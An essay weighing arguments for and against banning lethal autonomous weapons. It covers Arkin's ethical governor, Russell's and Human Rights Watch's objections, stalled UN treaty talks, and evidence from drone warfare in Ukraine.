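Scharre's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (World Economic Forum, 2017) reported that more than 30 countries had or were developing armed drones, and that people controlled all their attacks. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he said tens of thousands of drones were on the front lines in Ukraine, still mostly remote-controlled and not working together as swarms. The 2024 attack near Bakhmut, in which drones apparently chose their own victims, was an exception at the time.

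But the gap is narrowing because both armies jam the radio signals that pilots depend on. Manufacturers have responded with software that guides the drone through the last stretch without the pilot, once the pilot has picked a target. Letting the software pick the target too is a modest further step, and jamming gives both sides a reason to take it.

The war in Ukraine supports much of Ackerman's argument. Ukraine builds millions of drones, largely from commercial parts, as he would have predicted. The letter's signatories were also partly right, since they foresaw cheap, mass-produced weapons and autonomy within years rather than decades. Scharre's chicken wire defense has had mixed results. Ukrainian troops hang nets over long stretches of road, and these do stop drones, but by most estimates drones still cause the majority of casualties at the front.

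The signatories had wanted a ban before any of this happened. By June 2021, hope of such an early ban had faded. *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, lists a new *Spectrum* article, "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned", by Russell, Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Tegmark.

Diplomatic support for a treaty has grown much faster than agreement. Writing in Issues in Science and Technology in 2022, Russell counted 30 countries in favour, with the United States and Russia opposed. The number in favour has since passed 120. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution urging progress towards negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous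 lethal weapons, but not on developing them. However, it defines them very narrowly. One condition is that nobody can switch the weapon off, and few armies would want a weapon like that.

The UN secretary-general and the ICRC asked states in 2023 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, but states will miss that deadline. The CCW's review conference in November 2026 gave the expert group two more years and did not decide whether the instrument the group is drafting will be legally binding. This outcome supports the prediction that the major powers would not give these weapons up. It is not evidence either way on whether a ban would work if they did, because nobody has tried one.

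A researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that governments are weighing political commitments and continued dialogue as well as a binding treaty, at a time when distrust between them is rife. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, wants to move the talks to a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none", which in practice means the UN General Assembly. Campaigners have left the CCW before. When its members would not ban landmines outright in 1996, sympathetic governments negotiated their own treaty within about a year, without the United States, Russia or China.

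## Could armed robots reduce civilian deaths?

Ackerman also opposed a ban because he thought it might lead to more deaths. In the passages of his 2015 article that Gizmodo quoted, he reduced the rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force, to a few questions: whether the target has a weapon, whether it is pointed at you, whether anyone has fired it, and whether you have been hit. He thought existing sensors could detect all of this, so he was confident that robots could see well enough to follow the rules.

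The robot would not have to be perfect either, he argued. If a driverless car is, say, 5 percent more likely than you are to keep you safe, you should let it drive. If armed robots could reduce casualties in the same way, he asked, "aren't we then ethically obligated to develop them?"

A soldier can use his four questions to decide when to shoot back, but armies also shell positions and bomb convoys that are not shooting at them. The attacker then has to work out whether the people there are combatants, and carrying a rifle doesn't prove that they are in places where farmers keep guns. The car comparison also has a weakness, because engineers can count a car's crashes per mile on ordinary roads, where almost nobody is trying to fool it, but an enemy would learn what the robot takes for a civilian and dress that way.

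### Why soldiers kill civilians

Arkin's version of the argument is stronger because it starts from how badly people behave in war. In IEEE Spectrum he listed possible reasons why war crimes persist. Some concern the soldiers themselves:

- a desire for revenge after heavy losses
- youth and immaturity
- poor training or inexperience
- dehumanising the enemy with derogatory names
- pleasure in the power of killing, or overwhelming frustration

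Others concern their commanders and the kind of war they are fighting:

- high turnover in the chain of command, which weakens leadership
- unclear orders, which soldiers may take as permission to break the law
- outside pressure, for example to produce a high body count
- no clearly defined enemy

Many of these causes were present at My Lai in March 1968, when American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers. Mines and booby traps had killed and wounded men from their company in the preceding weeks. A robot would not have wanted revenge, but it could still have been given bad orders. Officers had told the soldiers to expect that anyone still in the village that morning would be an enemy fighter or a sympathiser, and a robot with the same briefing would have had little reason to hold its fire.

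Arkin made his case again in late 2015 in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a debate with Human Rights Watch printed in Communications of the ACM. He cited a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, whose mental health team had surveyed about 1,300 soldiers and 450 marines in Iraq. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Roughly one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to say they had mistreated someone, which fits Arkin's view that emotion is part of the problem.

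He concluded that robots had an "unfortunate low bar" to clear. The survey is good evidence that many soldiers held alarming attitudes, but it doesn't show how high the bar is, because it didn't measure how many civilians the troops killed, or why. Many civilians die in attacks that are lawful or honestly mistaken, and a calmer attacker might have killed them too.

### Arkin's reasons for optimism

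Arkin gave four reasons in *Spectrum* why robots might do better:

1. They do not need to protect themselves. If a robot is unsure of its target it can wait, even at the risk of its own destruction.
2. Engineers can build them without emotions that cloud judgment or lead to anger and frustration.
3. They can combine more information from more sources before firing than a person could in the time available.
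4. A robot working alongside soldiers could record and report violations by anyone on the battlefield, and its presence might make the soldiers behave better.

In Communications of the ACM he added that robots could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to read new information as confirming what they already expect. His example was the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's computer had recorded it climbing.

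Automated systems can also contribute to deaths by misidentifying targets. In March 2003, the software of an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen on the jet.

A bigger gap in Arkin's list is that much of it doesn't require an autonomous weapon. A remotely piloted drone also has no life to protect. Vice's writer, who mostly sided with Ackerman, pointed out that software able to tell civilians from combatants could instead help soldiers do so. Arkin himself suggested advisory systems for soldiers, and cruise missiles that could determine when not to fire. A machine that could block a human's shot but not fire on its own would provide much of the benefit he describes. Full autonomy adds speed and the ability to fight when the enemy jams the radio link. Armies value both, but neither does much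 to protect civilians unless the weapon already chooses its targets well.

### The ethical governor

Arkin had tried to build part of what he was proposing. With US Army funding, his group at Georgia Tech designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It is a program that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It works roughly as follows:

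1. It collects the available evidence about the target and its surroundings.
2. It compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the robot's orders actually require an attack on this target. If they do not, the robot holds fire, even though nothing forbids the shot.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and protected buildings, and looks for a weapon and aim point that keep this harm acceptable given the military importance of the target. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

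Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in computer simulations. They based one scenario on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces watching by drone did not fire on a large group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor blocked the simulated strike because the group was in a cemetery. In another scenario, it allowed an attack after choosing a weapon and release point to limit damage to nearby buildings.

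The tests showed that software can apply rules correctly to facts it already has, but not that a robot can discover those facts, since the simulation supplied the identity of the targets and the location of the cemetery. Sharkey has told a story about marines who had trapped insurgents in an alley when they noticed that the men were carrying a coffin. The marines took off their helmets and let them pass. A programmer can mark cemeteries on a map in advance, but a robot in that alley would have had to recognize the coffin and its significance on its own.

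In *Spectrum*, Arkin acknowledged that "profound technological challenges" remained, including telling targets apart on the spot and recognising people who are out of the fight.

### Distinction and judgment

Sharkey doubted that better sensors would solve the problem. Ackerman's cameras and lasers can identify a human being, but whether that person is a combatant often depends on what he is doing and why. A man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or clearing a ditch. The law also lacks a definition that programmers could use. It largely defines civilians as people who are not combatants, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.

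Human Rights Watch (2016) argued more broadly that machines were unlikely to be able to comply reliably with humanitarian law, because human reason and judgment are difficult to program. This has proved a poor forecast about software in general, because engineers no longer have to write judgment down as rules and can instead train systems on examples. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), an article in a Harvard law journal, puts it better, arguing that nobody seriously doubts the technology will improve and that the open question is how much.

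Proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians, is harder to learn from examples because people disagree about the right answers. There is no accepted scale for how many civilian lives a bridge is worth. Arkin's governor relies on people to rate the target's military importance beforehand. That could work for a column of tanks, but a bridge may lose most of its military value an hour after the enemy has crossed it.

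The Harvard article also proposes a stricter test than Ackerman's. It would allow an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers. That may take decades for close fighting in dense cities, or never happen, but the prospects are better in the air and at sea. This test is better than requiring a robot to beat the human average, since a robot could do that by performing very well against warships while killing more people than soldiers would in a crowded street.

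A later article in Communications of the ACM argues that any violation of humanitarian law must override such calculations of costs and benefits. It is right that an army cannot excuse an unlawful attack by pointing to lives saved elsewhere. But an honest mistake by a careful attacker is not necessarily a violation, and it would still matter if robots made fewer such mistakes.

### Arkin's conditions

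In his reply to Human Rights Watch, Arkin proposed using armed robots only for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in the Korean Demilitarized Zone. He hoped a robot would need only "bounded morality" there, meaning the rules for that one situation. He wanted armies to use the robots in high-intensity wars between states, where he thought they would meet fewer civilians than in counterinsurgency. Armies would introduce them gradually and use them alongside soldiers, and people could override them while they were running.

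These limits are sensible, but they weaken his case. His survey evidence comes from the counterinsurgency in Iraq, the kind of war he would keep robots out of. Clearing rooms is also an odd choice for an early mission, because the rooms may be in apartment blocks with families inside. According to the Harvard article, robots' prospects are worst in this sort of close urban fighting.

Arkin wanted a moratorium on both developing and deploying the weapons until research showed whether robots could protect civilians better. If they could not, he was open to a ban. But he also wanted a "robust research agenda", and he never explained how to distinguish permitted research from suspended development. He also set no date or test for deciding that the research had failed. In *Spectrum* he admitted that a moratorium was hard to envision unless someone showed that the weapons clearly violated the laws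 of war.

He had a sharper answer for colleagues who thought the goal unattainable. If AI researchers declared that machines could never outperform soldiers, even in narrow situations where people are at their worst, he wrote, they would in effect be saying that AI itself was unattainable. That is a fair reply to anyone who says "never", but it doesn't address the concern of the 2015 letter's signatories, who feared the effects of weapons that worked.

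Arkin also accused Human Rights Watch of inconsistency. The group had called using precision-guided munitions in cities a moral imperative, and he thought autonomous weapons might amount to mobile precision-guided munitions. The comparison holds only in part, because guidance helps a bomb hit a target that a person has chosen, while an autonomous weapon also chooses the target.

### Accountability and dignity

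A court cannot punish a robot that kills civilians unlawfully. Human Rights Watch argues that the people who command or program it would often escape punishment too. Commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act, which is hard to prove when a machine does something unexpected. The programmer probably never intended the killing.

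Arkin's research included a partial remedy, a "responsibility advisor" that would require a named person to accept responsibility before a mission and would log any decision to override the governor. These records, together with the robot's recordings, could give investigators better evidence than soldiers' memories. The evidence would help convict someone who knowingly sent out an unreliable weapon, but it would do little to hold a commander responsible for trusting, with good reason, a machine that then failed.

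Human accountability for killing civilians in war is already weak, and armed robots would probably weaken it further. For the My Lai massacre, a court martial convicted only one man, Lieutenant William Calley, who served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest.

My Lai also complicates Arkin's claim that a lack of emotion is an advantage. During the massacre, a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, got the villagers out and reported what he had seen. Arkin's robot observer might have sent the report, but compassion and outrage moved Thompson to act, and a machine without anger would presumably lack those emotions too. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, notes that autonomous weapons would suit repression because they are immune to "pleas for mercy". Human soldiers might refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd.

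Some opponents would object even if robots killed fewer people. They think letting a machine decide that someone should die is an affront to human dignity, because a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges such critiques, including the claim that a decision to kill requires a combatant to suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. Much ordinary warfare would fail to meet that requirement, since artillery crews rarely see the people they kill and drone pilots may be on another continent.

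A more persuasive version of the objection is that somebody should at least consider whether a particular person ought to die before a weapon kills them. But a family living near the front might reasonably prefer the weapon less likely to kill them, whether a human or a machine chooses the targets. Casualty figures could not resolve this disagreement.

### Whose robots?

Arkin's argument depends on the robots' owners wanting to spare civilians, a point Russell pressed in January 2016. He argued that if even the well-trained soldiers of civilised nations are so bad at following the rules of war that robots could do better, it is inconsistent to expect dictators and terrorists to use their robots lawfully. He also doubted that owners would always leave the "humanitarian setting" at 100 percent.

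The objection does not refute Arkin's claim that a robot could outperform a soldier. A careful army might build such a robot and save lives with it. But the ethical governor is software, and an army that wants to massacre a village can delete it. Any estimate of the effects of allowing these weapons has to include the armies that would do that.

Arkin came closest to an answer in Communications of the ACM, noting that some people think existing humanitarian law may adequately protect civilians from misuse of the weapons. This answer is weak because the people Russell had in mind already ignore that law. Ackerman could have given a better answer, that such people would ignore a ban too. A ban might still make mass-produced weapons harder for them to get, however.

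### Fewer deaths per attack, more attacks

Russell found another hidden assumption in Arkin's argument, that the occasions for killing would stay the same because armies would send robots only where they would otherwise have sent soldiers. He compared this to expecting armies to use cruise missiles only where they once used spears. Tegmark had dismissed the casualty argument in 2015 for a similar reason. He thought it would be relevant only if the United States alone built the weapons and the number of conflicts stayed the same.

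A hypothetical example shows why this matters. The numbers are invented.

| Case | Attacks | Civilian deaths per attack | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Robots, same number of attacks | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Robots, three times as many attacks | 300 | 1 | 300 |

In the last row, total deaths rise by half even though the robots kill half as many civilians per attack. In general, if deaths per attack fall by a fraction s, total deaths rise once the number of attacks grows by a factor of more than 1 / (1 − s). If robots halve the deaths per attack, the break-even point is twice as many attacks, and if they cut deaths per attack by 90 percent, it is ten times as many. With the 5 percent improvement in Ackerman's car example, about 5 percent more attacks would cancel the benefit.

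Armed robots could also reduce deaths if a small robot replaced an artillery barrage, which would have killed far more people than a rifleman, or if an army with robots won sooner. But the argument for a moral duty to build armed robots needs some estimate of how often armies would use them, and neither Ackerman nor Arkin gave one in *Spectrum*.

In the passage Vice quoted, Ackerman agreed there was a risk that robots would make force easier to choose, but said it had existed "ever since someone realized that they could throw a rock". Ballistic and cruise missiles already let states attack with little danger to themselves, so the barrier to using force was already low. Here too he blamed the people who use weapons, not the technology.

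*Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012) tells much the same history, from stones through bows and cannon to missiles, but treats it as a reason for concern. We can't tell from the history alone how large the next step will be. Cruise missiles are expensive, and they cannot search a building or hold a street. Governments have needed soldiers for those jobs and have had to explain to voters why some of them died, a restraint that robots could largely remove.

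Remotely piloted drones offer some evidence. The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 onwards, though it was not willing to fight an open ground war there. In 2013 Barack Obama, who had ordered most of the strikes, warned that they could lead a president to see them as "a cure-all for terrorism". It is hard to know how many of the strikes would have happened without drones, or whether ground offensives would have killed more civilians. Still, Obama thought drones made force more tempting, which counts against Ackerman's view that the bar for using force could hardly fall further. If leaders use force more when it is easier for them, weapons that make it easier will lead to more of it, whoever is to blame.

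*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* warns that autonomous weapons may make wars more frequent and the world less stable, even if the weapons kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would.

Accuracy does little to protect civilians when the attacker wants to hit them, as the war in Ukraine shows. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry reported that Russian drone attacks along the Dnipro in Kherson province had killed almost 150 civilians since the previous July. Operators followed people on live video and dropped explosives on them, and the commission concluded that these attacks were crimes against humanity. They support Arkin's low opinion of human conduct in war, but they support Russell's position at least as much, because the operators could already see whom they were attacking and better sensors would not have saved anyone.

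Humans directed those attacks, but Arkin's argument requires comparing them with attacks directed by software. Data on software-directed attacks are difficult to collect because a drone's wreckage may not show whether a pilot or the software chose the target. UN monitors in Ukraine publish civilian casualties from short-range drones as a single category.
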